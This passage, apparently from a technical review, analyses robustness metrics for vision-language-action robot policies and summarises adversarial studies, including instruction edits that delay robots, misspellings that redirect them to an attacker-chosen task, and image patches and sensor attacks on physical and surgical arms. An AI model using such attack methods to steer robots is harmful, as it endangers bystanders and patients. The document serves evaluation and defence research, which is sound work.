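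*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) reports both the worst-case drop and the share of conditions beyond a threshold. It tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images and often form the core of a VLA, under 133 image distortions. Its severe-failure rate is the share of distortions that remove more than a tenth of a model's clean accuracy. On the MMBench question set, Molmo2-8B had the largest worst-case drop of the nine models, at 33.9 points, but only 4.5% of the distortions caused severe failures. InternVL3.5-4B had a smaller worst-case drop of 30.5 points but a higher severe-failure rate of 9.8%.

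Another measure is the mean drop on the worst share of tasks. Statisticians call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Put the drops on N tasks in order, from the largest, d₁, to the smallest, d_N, and choose a share α such that αN is a whole number k. Then

CVaR_α = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k.

When α is 100%, this is the ordinary mean, and when α is 1/N, it is the worst-case drop. A researcher can choose any α in between.

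CVaR came to robotics from finance. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) proposed it as one suitable measure for robots, and noted that the committee that sets international banking rules had replaced quantiles with CVaR for market risk in 2014. Majumdar and Pavone imagined an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's future costs. Depositing the mean cost would not cover a rare, expensive crash, but depositing the worst possible cost would often be excessive. Considering only the worst case would also be too cautious in design, since a self-driving car designed only to avoid every crash would never drive.

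They then set out six conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet. One is that if a robot's cost is at least as high as another's in every outcome, the measure must not rate it as less risky. The mean, the worst case and CVaR meet all six conditions, but the mean plus the variance fails this one. In their example, a robot with equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 scores 3.75, while one with costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 scores 3.44. The second robot's cost is never lower and sometimes higher, but it is rated as less risky because its costs vary less. A measure of robustness that adds a penalty for spread to the mean drop could have the same flaw. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) reviews later uses of CVaR and related measures in planning, controlling and verifying robots.

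CVaR also equals the largest mean drop an adversary can cause by changing how often each task occurs, within a limit. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this equivalence to train policies that tolerate errors in their model of the world. With α at 10%, the adversary can make any task up to ten times as frequent as it was in the test. In the example, under attack B, the adversary would give the robot only the tenth task, and the mean drop would be 95 points.

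For robots, CVaR has to be calculated from success rates for tasks or conditions, because single rollouts score either one or zero. If a robot fails at least a tenth of its rollouts, the worst tenth are all failures, so CVaR at 10% is zero whether the robot fails 10% of the time or 90%.

### The same measures on real data

LIBERO-MOR tests each policy in 66 settings, one for each combination of perturbation and severity. The next table applies the measures to four of the policies. The worst seven settings are about a tenth of the total.

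| Policy | Mean success | Standard deviation | Settings that leave under half of clean success | Mean success, worst seven settings | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.7 | 18.1 | 12 | 19.3 | 0.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 59.5 | 14.8 | 13 | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48.6 | 21.4 | 21 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| UniVLA | 39.7 | 17.7 | 27 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

*Per cent, except the standard deviation (points) and the number of settings, calculated from the results in Chen and colleagues.*

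π0.5 has the better mean, but TBD-VLA does better in its worst settings, with 27.5% success against 19.3%. Someone who expects a normal mix of faults might choose π0.5, and someone more worried about bad conditions might choose TBD-VLA. The standard deviation is less helpful here. It is slightly lower for UniVLA than for π0.5, although UniVLA does worse on every other measure except the worst single setting.

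Each policy almost always fails in at least one setting, so the worst setting barely distinguishes them. Comparing their largest drops would even favour UniVLA, which lost at most 78.5 points, while π0.5 lost up to 97. Because of this floor effect, the table gives the success rate in the worst seven settings instead of the drop.

The threshold for a severe failure needs to suit the data. Saxena and colleagues use a loss of more than a tenth of clean performance, and by that criterion 65 of π0.5's 66 settings would count as severe failures. Half of the clean success rate is a more useful threshold here, but any threshold makes some results depend on very few rollouts. With moderately false readings of the gripper's position, π0.5 succeeded in 48.0% of 200 rollouts, and half of its clean rate is 48.5%. One more success would have reduced the number of settings in which π0.5 fell below half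 its clean rate from 12 to 11.

The success rate for each of these settings is an average over 40 tasks, so it doesn't show how much results vary between tasks. A 50% rate could mean that the robot succeeds half the time on every task, or that it always succeeds on 20 tasks and always fails on the other 20.

### Whether the same rollouts fail each time

Success rates also don't measure how much the failures under different perturbations overlap. If a robot succeeds in 75% of rollouts under each of two perturbations, the share of starting states from which it succeeds under both could be anywhere from 50% to 75%.

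Sawada and Kasahara measured this overlap for six policies. They took 400 starting states from LIBERO, ten for each task, and applied six perturbations to each one, first separately and then all together. Let Y_a(x) be 1 if the robot succeeds from starting state x under perturbation a, and 0 if it fails. The share of starting states that survive every separate perturbation is

S_conj = (1/400) Σ_x Y₁(x) × Y₂(x) × … × Y₆(x).

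This measures the worst case for each starting state, because a failure under any of the six perturbations makes the product zero. If failures under the six perturbations were independent, the share of starting states with no failures would equal the product of the six success rates. For five of the policies, the share was higher than that product at every severity, so failures tended to fall on the same starting states. The difference was 4.6 points for OpenVLA-OFT at the mildest severity.

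Success rates can also differ widely between types of perturbation. At the strongest severity, UniVLA succeeded in 88.8% of rollouts with changed lighting but only 3.8% with a changed camera.

Average success rates can also hide the effect of combining perturbations. With all six combined at medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT failed from 54 starting states where it had succeeded under each perturbation separately, and succeeded from 55 where it had failed under at least one. More than a quarter of the outcomes changed, but the success rate moved by only a quarter of a percentage point because the changes nearly cancelled out.

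Some of these changes could be random. Sawada and Kasahara reran the tests for three policies that act partly at random, and the shares of new failures and new successes moved by less than 3 points. But purely random changes would also give stable totals. The result for OpenVLA-OFT is stronger evidence, because the researchers don't treat that policy as random.

### Objections to worst-case figures

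The worst case researchers measure depends on what they test. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 perturbations and concluded that actions were the most fragile component. Action noise equal to 2.5% of the permitted range lowered π0's success rate to 52.4%, and 5% made it fail completely. In LIBERO-MOR, the policies retained more of their performance under action perturbations than under perturbations in any other domain except the environment. The two studies used different policies, noise types and noise strengths, so each finding can be true of its own tests.

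Tests that use a fixed list of environment changes can miss much more harmful ones. π0.5 retained 78.8% of its success when Chen and colleagues added objects or changed the objects' weight and friction. When *Eva-VLA* (2025) instead searched for the most harmful 3D transformations of the objects, π0.5's failure rate rose from 4% to 86%.

The worst result depends on the list of tests, so there is good reason to publish the list with the result. This isn't a reason to prefer the mean, which depends on the same list. Apart from sampling error, the worst result is a lower limit on the possible damage. The mean has no comparable interpretation unless the tests resemble the robot's actual use.

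Worst-case figures are also noisy, and picking the largest of many measured drops tends to overstate the damage, as it does with searched instructions. *HandsOn* cautions that a task with no successes in ten trials need not have a true success rate of zero. A robot that succeeds 20% of the time would fail ten trials in a row about 11% of the time. Each task in each LIBERO-MOR setting has only five trials, and the same robot would fail all five about 33% of the time. Which task scores worst in such a benchmark therefore depends partly on chance.

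The evidence for the worst settings is stronger. π0.5 failed all 200 rollouts under strong defocus blur, which chance can't plausibly explain. Averaging the worst tenth of results also reduces noise, but removing the selection bias still requires new rollouts.

The most serious objection to relying on a single worst case is that the test may be faulty or impossible. One LIBERO-MOR perturbation removes details from the instruction but keeps the original success test. In the Spatial suite, the missing words may specify which of two identical bowls to move, so even a perfect policy might have to guess. TBD-VLA's success rate of about 39% under this perturbation may therefore partly reflect missing information rather than a weakness in the policy. A policy that has memorised which bowl is usually the target would score higher without understanding the instruction any better.

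Comparing policies is a simple check. If one policy often succeeds in a setting, the setting can't be impossible in general.

| Setting, at its strongest | π0.5 | TBD-VLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.0 | 55.5 | 1.5 |
| Motion blur | 0.5 | 64.5 | 2.0 |
| No readings of the robot's own position | 70.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Distractor instruction | 71.0 | 60.5 | 0.0 |

*Success rates in per cent, from Chen and colleagues.*

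Each near-total failure in this table occurs in a setting where another policy succeeds more than half the time, so the failures reflect real differences between the systems, although the software connecting each policy to the simulator could cause some of them. If every policy fails, the researchers need another way to check whether the task is still possible, such as asking a person to control the robot with the same images and instructions.

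A search for difficult scenes can also account for feasibility from the start. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) adjusts the failure rate for feasibility and prioritizes scenes near the limit of what the policy can do. This makes the scenes more useful for improving the policy, but the search may pass over feasible scenes in which the policy always fails, which are the ones an attacker would want to find.

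## What the robot does: longer paths, rule violations and steered actions

A success rate records whether the robot completed its task, but not whether it broke a safety rule, such as a force limit, along the way. Recording both gives four possible outcomes for each rollout. Suppose 100 attacked rollouts turn out as follows.

| | No rule broken | Rule broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 45 | 15 | 60 |
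| Task not completed | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The success rate is 60% no matter how the rollouts divide within each row, so a harmless stop counts the same as a collision. An attack could make 30 more of the completed rollouts break a rule without changing the success rate.

The share of rollouts that succeed without any violation is 45% here. In symbols, it is

(1/N) Σ Sᵢ(1 − Vᵢ),

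where Sᵢ is 1 if rollout i succeeds and Vᵢ is 1 if the robot breaks at least one rule during it. Readers can't calculate this figure from the success rate and the violation rate. With 60% success and violations in 25% of rollouts, it could be anywhere from 35%, if every violation happened in a successful rollout, to 60%, if none did. Li and colleagues describe a plot of success against violations for comparing policies, which leaves the same uncertainty.

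### Measures of contact and motion

The violation rate is the share of rollouts with at least one violation, so a rollout with one light touch counts the same as one with fifty hard blows. The formula in the survey by Li and colleagues compares each of the robot's actions with a set of unsafe actions. But moving the gripper two centimetres to the left is unsafe only if something is in the way, so a working test also has to check the robot's surroundings.

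Another measure, the collision rate, counts contacts and divides by the length of the rollout:

(1/N) Σ cᵢ/Tᵢ,

where cᵢ is the number of collisions in rollout i and Tᵢ its number of steps. An attack that slows the robot down can lower this rate while causing more collisions, since two collisions in 100 steps give 0.02 and three in 200 steps give 0.015. The rate also ignores how severe each collision is. CostNav, a navigation benchmark that the survey describes, subtracts a cost for each kind of damage from the value of the completed task. A scrape then matters less than broken equipment, but the result depends on the prices that the researchers choose.

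Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, measured how robots move, using only their recorded positions.

| Measure | Calculation | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | simulated time from the first step to the last | hesitation, repeated attempts |
| Path length | Σ ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖, where xₜ is the gripper's position at step t | detours |
| Jerk | average of ‖xₜ₊₃ − 3xₜ₊₂ + 3xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖ / Δt³, where Δt is the time between steps | abrupt changes of motion |
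| Gripper movement | total change in the distance between the two fingers, opening and closing | dropped objects, missed grasps |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and high jerk wears out a robot arm. Jerk is very sensitive to small tremors. At ten steps per second, a single position that is one millimetre out of line can add 3 metres per second cubed to two of the terms in the average jerk, but it lengthens the path by at most two millimetres.

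In one rollout, the VLA π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate. The success test recorded this as an ordinary success, although jerk and gripper movement were higher than in a clean run.

Success weighted by path length combines success rate and path length in one score. Each success counts as the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the actual path, and each failure counts as zero. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time with paths 25% longer than necessary scores 48%, the same as a robot that succeeds 48% of the time and always takes the shortest possible path.

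### Delay and violations under edited instructions

*SABER* tested whether edited instructions could make robots slower or rougher as well as less successful. A small language model changed letters, replaced words or added clauses, with a limit of 200 character edits. The researchers trained it by trial and error against π0.5 on 28 LIBERO tasks, then tested it on 12 others against π0.5 and five other VLAs. Each policy had five rollouts per task, or 15 per suite.

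| Suite | Success, % | Steps per rollout | Violations per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6 → 86.7 | 127 → 248 | 601 → 638 |
| Object | 97.8 → 88.9 | 149 → 210 | 685 → 680 |
| Goal | 100.0 → 51.1 | 104 → 263 | 272 → 704 |
| Long | 82.2 → 66.7 | 355 → 408 | 913 → 1,269 |
| All four | 93.9 → 73.3 | 184 → 282 | 618 → 823 |

*Averages over six policies, without and with the attack, from SABER.*

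Across all four suites, rollouts became 55% longer and violations rose by 33%. Each column of the table comes from a separately trained attack, so the experiments don't show that any one instruction has all three effects.

The failure attack changed 13 characters on average, the violation attack 64 and the delay attack 122. The instruction "Pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket" is only 52 characters long, so the delay attack usually went well beyond a small edit. Its tools could add requests to verify the result or to split the task into stages. A robot that followed such a request would take longer even if nothing had gone wrong.

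Training the attacker mainly made the edits smaller. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose language model, used the same editing tools without this training and lowered success by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 for SABER. The increases it caused in steps and violations were within two percentage points of SABER's, but it changed more than twice as many characters.

Some of the increase in steps may come from failures, because a failed rollout normally runs until the time limit. Suppose successful rollouts take 100 steps and the limit is 500. If an attack makes 14% of the rollouts fail and doesn't affect the rest, the average length rises by 56%. SABER's tables don't give the success rate under the delay attack, so it's unclear how much the successful rollouts slowed down. One policy, GR00T-N1.5, also accounts for much of the increase on the Spatial suite. It went from 134 steps to 515, and without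 it the suite's increase is 55% instead of 95%.

The violation counts are even harder to interpret. They cover collisions, joint limits, excessive force and abnormal movements, but SABER gives no thresholds. Without an attack, the policies completed 94% of their tasks and still averaged 618 violations per rollout, or more than three per step. These can't all be accidents, and the simulator may be counting ordinary contact, such as fingers touching the bowl they are lifting, several times per step. If so, a 33% increase could mean more crashes or just more handling of objects.

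Nearly all of the increase in violations comes from the Goal and Long suites. Violations fell in seven of the 24 combinations of policy and suite, even though the attacker's training rewarded them. The largest fall was for the policy InternVLA-M1 on the Spatial suite, from 476 per rollout to 130.

A longer rollout also gives the robot more time to touch things. On the Goal suite, the delay attack multiplied the number of steps by 2.5, and the violation attack multiplied the number of violations by 2.6. If the violation attack lengthened rollouts by a similar factor, the robots kept going for longer without becoming rougher. Reporting violations per step alongside the total would test this, as would counting only contacts above a stated force.

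### Motion in rollouts that still succeed

Higham and colleagues compared successful rollouts with and without the seven kinds of LIBERO-Plus change, none of which is an attack. For each task, they calculated the percentage change in each measure's average, then took the median over the ten tasks in a suite. They ran π0.5 and another VLA, VLANeXt, on all four suites, but ran OpenVLA-OFT only on the Spatial suite.

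| What changes | π0.5 success | π0.5 duration | π0.5 jerk | VLANeXt success | VLANeXt duration | VLANeXt jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.8 | – | – | 99.2 | – | – |
| Background | 97.1 | +10.3 | −1.6 | 95.2 | +6.3 | −0.4 |
| Camera | 69.7 | +22.5 | +24.1 | 68.0 | +4.2 | +3.2 |
| Instruction | 90.8 | +6.7 | −3.1 | 75.1 | +4.7 | −8.1 |
| Light | 98.6 | +5.4 | −3.1 | 97.4 | +1.0 | −0.8 |
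| Objects | 97.9 | +2.4 | −1.0 | 88.6 | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| Robot's starting position | 84.9 | +12.0 | +8.1 | 61.6 | +4.5 | +6.8 |
| Sensor noise | 93.2 | +13.6 | +6.6 | 87.5 | −1.9 | +3.9 |

*Success rates in per cent and changes in successful rollouts in per cent, for the Spatial suite, from Higham and colleagues.*

With a changed camera, the success rates of π0.5 and VLANeXt differed by less than two percentage points, but their motion differed much more. Successful π0.5 rollouts took 22.5% longer and had 24.1% more jerk and 37.8% more gripper movement. For VLANeXt, all three increases were below 5%. The extra gripper movement suggests that π0.5 was dropping objects or missing grasps and retrying, although these events weren't measured directly.

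A new background lowered π0.5's success rate by only 1.7 points, but the successful rollouts took about 10% longer and had 26.4% more gripper movement. A table of success rates alone would make π0.5 look almost perfectly robust.

These percentages compare each policy with its own clean runs, so they don't show which policy moves more smoothly. A policy with very smooth clean motion can have a large percentage increase and still be the smoother of the two. Someone choosing between robots would also need the measurements in metres and seconds.

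Success and motion tend to worsen together. Over 63 combinations of policy, suite and change, the researchers found that the loss of success had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the increase in gripper movement, 0.52 with the increase in duration and 0.43 with the increase in jerk. The correlation for path length was about zero, and path length changed little overall. The 63 combinations share policies and tasks, so they provide less evidence than 63 independent ones would.

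### The bias in looking only at successes

Measuring only successful rollouts can hide damage, because a perturbation also changes which rollouts succeed. Suppose a robot succeeds in 100 clean rollouts. In 80 of them it grasps the bowl on the first try and takes 100 steps, and in the other 20 it drops the bowl, tries again and takes 200 steps. The average is 120 steps. A perturbation then slows the 80 direct rollouts to 110 steps and makes the other 20 fail. The average for successful rollouts falls to 110 steps, so the robot seems 8% faster, although every remaining rollout is 10% slower.

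Comparing rollouts from the same starting states would reveal the delay, because the 80 that succeed both times took 100 steps without the perturbation. This comparison would still leave out the robot's behaviour in the 20 lost rollouts, so the researchers would need to report the motion and violations in failed rollouts separately.

The results for VLANeXt may include this bias. Reworded instructions lowered its success on the Spatial suite by 24 points, but the successful rollouts had 8.1% less jerk and slightly shorter paths. The new wording may have led to calmer movement or made the difficult rollouts fail. Higham and colleagues compare changes task by task, which prevents a hard task from distorting the average just by having fewer successes, but doesn't correct for hard starting positions within a task.

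Some changes made successful rollouts more alike. Under altered lighting on the Goal suite, the variation in gripper movement fell by 28% for π0.5 and 21% for VLANeXt. The researchers again suggest that robots might have stopped recovering from missed grasps, which would leave only direct rollouts among the successes. But success fell by only 5.5 and 6.8 points, and a few extreme values barely change the median absolute deviation, the measure of variation used here. Lost recoveries are therefore unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

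Changing the camera made successful behaviour more varied for every policy and suite tested. On the Spatial suite, π0.5's completion times varied more than twice as much. A person working next to the robot would find it harder to predict, even when it completed its tasks.

### Failures and recovery on a physical arm

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) examined failed attempts and recoveries on an inexpensive tabletop arm. Each of four policies was tested 20 times on each of four tasks, making 320 trials. The tasks were moving a pen, sorting blocks by colour, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. The results show how policies fail when motors are imprecise and joints are loose, without any adversarial input.

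ACT, a policy without language pretraining, succeeded in 27 of 80 trials, and the VLA SmolVLA succeeded in 26. But ACT's failures more often involved a "state mismatch", in which the robot carries on as if an earlier step had worked, for example by moving an empty gripper towards the box. The researchers recorded this mismatch in 52 of ACT's 53 failed trials and 38 of SmolVLA's 54.

The categories overlap heavily, although the paper says each failed trial has a single main cause. For ACT, the researchers recorded an unstable grasp in 94% of failures, a repeated action in 92% and a state mismatch in 98%. One missed grasp could plausibly lead to all three. The counts therefore describe what happened in the failed trials but don't support the paper's conclusion that poor execution was the dominant cause for every policy.

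Recovery rates differed more than success rates, but they depend on what counts as an opportunity to recover. The paper defines an opportunity as any failure event, yet it lists only seven opportunities for ACT in the colour-sorting task, where the grasp was unstable in 19 trials. The last column below instead counts one missed opportunity for every failed trial, plus one opportunity for every successful recovery.

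| Policy | Successes in 80 trials | Recoveries, as reported | Recoveries, counting all failed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27 | 2 of 31 (6%) | 2 of 55 (4%) |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 1 of 31 (3%) | 1 of 55 (2%) |
| Wall-X | 41 | 8 of 39 (21%) | 8 of 47 (17%) |
| π0.5 | 45 | 8 of 26 (31%) | 8 of 43 (19%) |

*Calculated from the trial counts in Yu and Qiu. The last column assumes that every recovery ended in success.*

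π0.5 and the VLA Wall-X recovered more often than ACT and SmolVLA by either count. π0.5 and Wall-X are nearly tied in the last column, so π0.5's higher reported rate may only reflect how the researchers identified opportunities.

Researchers could classify failures under attack in the same way to find out whether the attack causes more mistakes or prevents the robot from correcting them. They would need clean runs for comparison, because unstable grasps and repeated actions appeared in over 90% of failures even without an attack.

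### Steering the robot to a chosen outcome

In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, a typical attack misspells a word in the instruction, such as "staove" for "stove", and the robot puts the bowl on the plate instead. The table covers episodes in which the robot could do both the original task and the attacker's task when given a plain instruction for each.

| Policy | Original task failed | Failed and reached attacker's goal | Character edits |
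|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 2.6 |
| GR00T-N1 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 2.5 |
| π0-FAST | 96.9 | 95.6 | 2.4 |
| SmolVLA | 96.1 | 94.7 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.0 | 93.9 | 3.8 |
| MolmoAct | 95.7 | 93.4 | 3.1 |
| OpenVLA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 3.7 |
| Octo | 91.5 | 88.6 | 4.2 |
| VLA-0 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 5.4 |

*Percentages of qualifying episodes on LIBERO, from Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models. The paper calls the edit counts medians, but a median of whole numbers can't be 2.6, so they are probably means.*

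Between 97% and 99% of the failures ended in the state the attacker had chosen. This is partly because the search scores candidate instructions by how closely the robot's actions match the attacker's task. An attack aimed only at causing failure would probably produce more dropped bowls and missed grasps.

The search is also much more intensive than SABER's. SABER's failure attack lowered π0.5's success by 16.7 points on tasks outside SABER's training set. The redirection search instead runs candidate instructions on the episode it is attacking and stops when one works. In simulation, the final check was a single rollout with a fixed random seed, so the results don't show how often the same misspelling would work with other seeds.

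The researchers also checked whether the robot followed the attacker's task throughout the rollout. At each replanning step they asked the same policy for three movements from the same camera image: one for the altered instruction, one for the original and one for a plain request to do the attacker's task. Leaving out some weights, they calculated

d = ‖a_altered − a_attacker‖² / ‖a_original − a_attacker‖².

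A value of 0 means the robot moves exactly as it would if asked to do the attacker's task, and a value of 1 means it is as far from that movement as it would be under the original instruction. The altered instruction kept the robot closer to the attacker's task for most of the rollout, so the outcome didn't result from a single early mistake.

Much of this control depends on the misspelling reaching the policy. On the Goal suite, a spelling corrector reduced redirection of π0.5 from 95.1% to 31.8%, even though the search could adapt to the corrector. Replacing each instruction with the closest command on an approved list reduced redirection to 7.4%, but the robot also lost about 6% of its normal success and could no longer accept new kinds of request.

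Steering a robot can be more dangerous than just making it fail, because the attacker can choose the most harmful task the robot is able to do. Putting a bowl on the wrong plate is harmless, but the robot could use the same skill to put a cleaning chemical next to food. A redirected robot is doing a task it has learned, so its jerk, duration and collision count could all look normal. In the two-by-two table, the rollout would count as a failure without a violation unless the safety rules also covered where objects end up.

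The same researchers' tests on a physical arm have the opposite problem. Success at the original tasks also collapsed under the altered instructions. An operator stopped the arm if it hit the table, left the workspace or began an unsafe movement. Unless the object was already in place, the researchers scored a stopped trial as a failure at both the original task and the attacker's, just as they would if the robot had harmlessly missed its grasp.

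## From a measured drop to a judgement of safety

To judge whether a robot is safe where someone might attack it, we need to know how likely an attack is, how likely the attack is to cause harm, and how severe the harm would be. Let λ be the number of attacks per hour, P(k | attack) the chance that an attack causes harm of kind k, and c_k the severity of that harm. The expected harm per hour is then

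λ × Σ P(k | attack) × c_k.

An average drop in task success doesn't show how often anyone would attempt the attack, because researchers apply it in every attacked rollout. The drop also doesn't show how likely or how severe any harm would be, because it counts a harmless stop the same as a collision and leaves out harm in rollouts that succeed.

### Two robots in the wrong order

Suppose an attack lowers robot A's success rate from 90% to 60% and robot B's from 90% to 85%. Each of A's added failures is a stop, and each of B's is a collision.

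| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in success, points | 30 | 5 |
| Added failures per 100 attacked rollouts | 30 stops | 5 collisions |
| Cost, at €2 per stop and €1,000 per collision | €60 | €5,000 |

A's average drop is six times B's, but B's failures do more harm if a collision is more than six times as bad as a stop. At the prices in the table, B's failures cost 83 times as much as A's.

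The likelihood of an attack could reverse the order again. An attack on A might need only a printed sticker, while an attack on B might require breaking into the camera's software. If A faced attacks more than 83 times as often as B, it would cost its owner more.

### What a test without accidents can prove

Researchers could count dangerous events directly, but these may be too rare to appear in a test. Suppose a robot completes 1,000 attacked rollouts without one. If each rollout has an independent chance p of a dangerous event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000. This is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only rates above 0.3%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for any large number n of rollouts without an event:

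p ≤ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded. If each rollout takes a minute, 1,000 rollouts take 16.7 hours, and the limit is 3/16.7, or 0.18 dangerous events an hour. A robot that passed this test could still cause one every five and a half hours.

Machine-safety standards use much lower rates. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the parts of a machine's control system that protect people, defines five performance levels, from a (the least demanding) to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average rate of dangerous failures.

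| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Hours without an event needed to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 30,000 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 300,000 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1 million |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 3 million |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 million |

*Ranges from ISO 13849-1. The last column applies the rule of three.*

Showing that an event happens less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours of testing without one, or 342 years. A thousand simulations running at once would take only 125 days, but the result would be no more reliable than the simulator. Engineers usually calculate a machine's rate from the known failure rates of its components instead of testing the whole machine for that long, but this isn't possible for a neural network.

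The comparison with robot tests is loose, because the standard's rates apply to safety functions, such as a light curtain that stops an arm when someone reaches in, and the policy that moves the arm is not normally a safety function. But the gap between 0.18 an hour and one in a million is so wide that rollout tests can't replace a separate safety system.

### Random faults and chosen inputs

The rates in the standard describe faults that nobody chooses, such as a worn relay that sticks. For faults of this kind, the rate of harm is an average over the inputs that the machine meets,

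Σ q(x) × h(x),

where q(x) is how often input x occurs and h(x) is the chance that it leads to harm. A very dangerous input hardly affects this average if it almost never occurs.

An attacker changes q(x). Suppose one starting image in ten million makes a robot hit a bystander, and the robot starts a new task every minute. If images occur by chance, the robot would hit a bystander about six times in a million hours, which falls within level b. An attacker who finds that image and can show it to the robot every minute could cause 60 collisions an hour.

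Repeating an attack also raises the chance that it causes harm at least once. The 1,000 rollouts couldn't rule out a harm rate of 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, 230 attempts have an even chance of causing harm at least once, and at one attempt a minute they take less than four hours.

Engineers often protect against random faults by duplicating parts. If each of two sensors misses a person once in a thousand times, and the misses are independent, both miss once in a million. An attack that fools both sensors removes this protection. The same attack may also work on every robot that runs the same policy, whereas relays in different machines rarely fail on the same day.

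The rule of three has the same limitation. A thousand rollouts without harm under one attack put an upper limit on the rate of harm for that attack only, and a stronger attack within the same budget could cause harm far more often.

### From simulation to a physical arm

A safety judgement also depends on whether an attack works on hardware, because simulated failures don't hurt anyone. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the UADA, UPA and TMA patches and reported increases in failure of 100% in simulation and 43% on a physical arm. The simulated figure is a failure rate, not an increase, since OpenVLA already failed some rollouts without a patch.

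| Suite | No patch | UADA patch made with simulated images | UADA patch made with real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3 | 100.0 | 85.9 |
| Object | 11.6 | 100.0 | 49.5 |
| Goal | 20.8 | 100.0 | 32.1 |
| Long | 46.3 | 100.0 | 60.5 |
| Average | 23.5 | 100.0 | 57.0 |

*Failure rates of OpenVLA in simulation, in per cent, from Wang, Liu and colleagues. Averages are calculated.*

The physical test consisted of 100 trials on a UR10e industrial arm. The paper describes three kinds of task, while its supplement lists four: putting a carrot on a plate, putting corn on a plate, putting a carrot into a bowl, and turning a pot upright. Neither gives results for each task. The researchers used only tasks that the robot could do without the patch. With the patch, it failed 43% of the time on average.

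The 100% and the 43% come from different patches, so they don't show that the attack loses more than half its strength in the real world. The physical test appears to have used the patch made with real images, which caused 57.0% of simulated rollouts to fail, 33.5 points more than the clean rate. The physical increase may therefore have been larger than the simulated one, though the selection of tasks makes even this comparison rough.

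Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all their experiments on hardware in *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*. They trained three policies to control a da Vinci research robot in two tasks on artificial tissue. In debridement, the robot moved a piece of foam from the tissue into a container, and in suturing, it pushed a needle through a raised wound. The attacker could alter the camera images and knew the policy's parameters. In some attacks, the attacker aimed only to disrupt the task, and in others, the attacker tried to steer the robot's joints in a chosen direction.

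| Change to the images | Debridement: ACT | Debridement: Diffusion Policy | Debridement: π0 | Suturing: ACT | Suturing: Diffusion Policy | Suturing: π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Random noise | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Fixed pattern, to disrupt | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Fixed pattern, to steer | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| New pattern for each image, to disrupt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
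| New pattern for each image, to steer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation of a lighting change, to disrupt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation of a lighting change, to steer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Successes in ten trials, from Jin and colleagues.*

The abstract reports an average reduction of 61% over 560 physical experiments. The 61% is a drop in percentage points, from 71.7% to 11.1%, and the relative drop is 84%. The 560 experiments also include clean runs, random noise and tests of transfer between policies and tasks. For disruptive attacks on π0, the text gives an average drop of 67%, but the results in the table give 57 points.

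The attacks in the average differ greatly in practicality. The fixed pattern, which an attacker can compute in advance, lowered success by 41 points. Computing a new pattern for each image lowered it by 70 points, but took three to five seconds per image for Diffusion Policy and π0, so the attack would work only if the robot waited for each pattern. The imitation of a lighting change lowered success by almost as much as any attack could and took at most 20 milliseconds, but in most cases it altered the images more visibly.

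The failures included snapped needles and a gripper that shot past its target, which could injure a patient. The paper doesn't count these separately from harmless failures. An attack could also make every trial fail without giving the attacker control of the robot. When the attacker computed a new pattern for each image to steer π0 during suturing, success fell from five trials in ten to zero, but on average the target joint moved slightly in the opposite direction from the one the attacker intended.

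In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and physical attacks on a robot's sensors. Six attacks targeted cameras, using lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference or ultrasound, and two targeted microphones. The researchers first simulated the effects of these attacks, partly from recordings of real equipment, and tested them on LIBERO at three strengths. They then used settings found in simulation to attack a physical arm that moved blocks, with ten trials for each attack and policy.

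| Policy | Simulated, no attack | Simulated, strong camera attacks | Physical, no attack | Physical, camera attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 15.6% | 5 of 10 | 0 of 60 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 71.8% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 60 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 75.2% | 10 of 10 | 11 of 60 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 75.2% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 60 |

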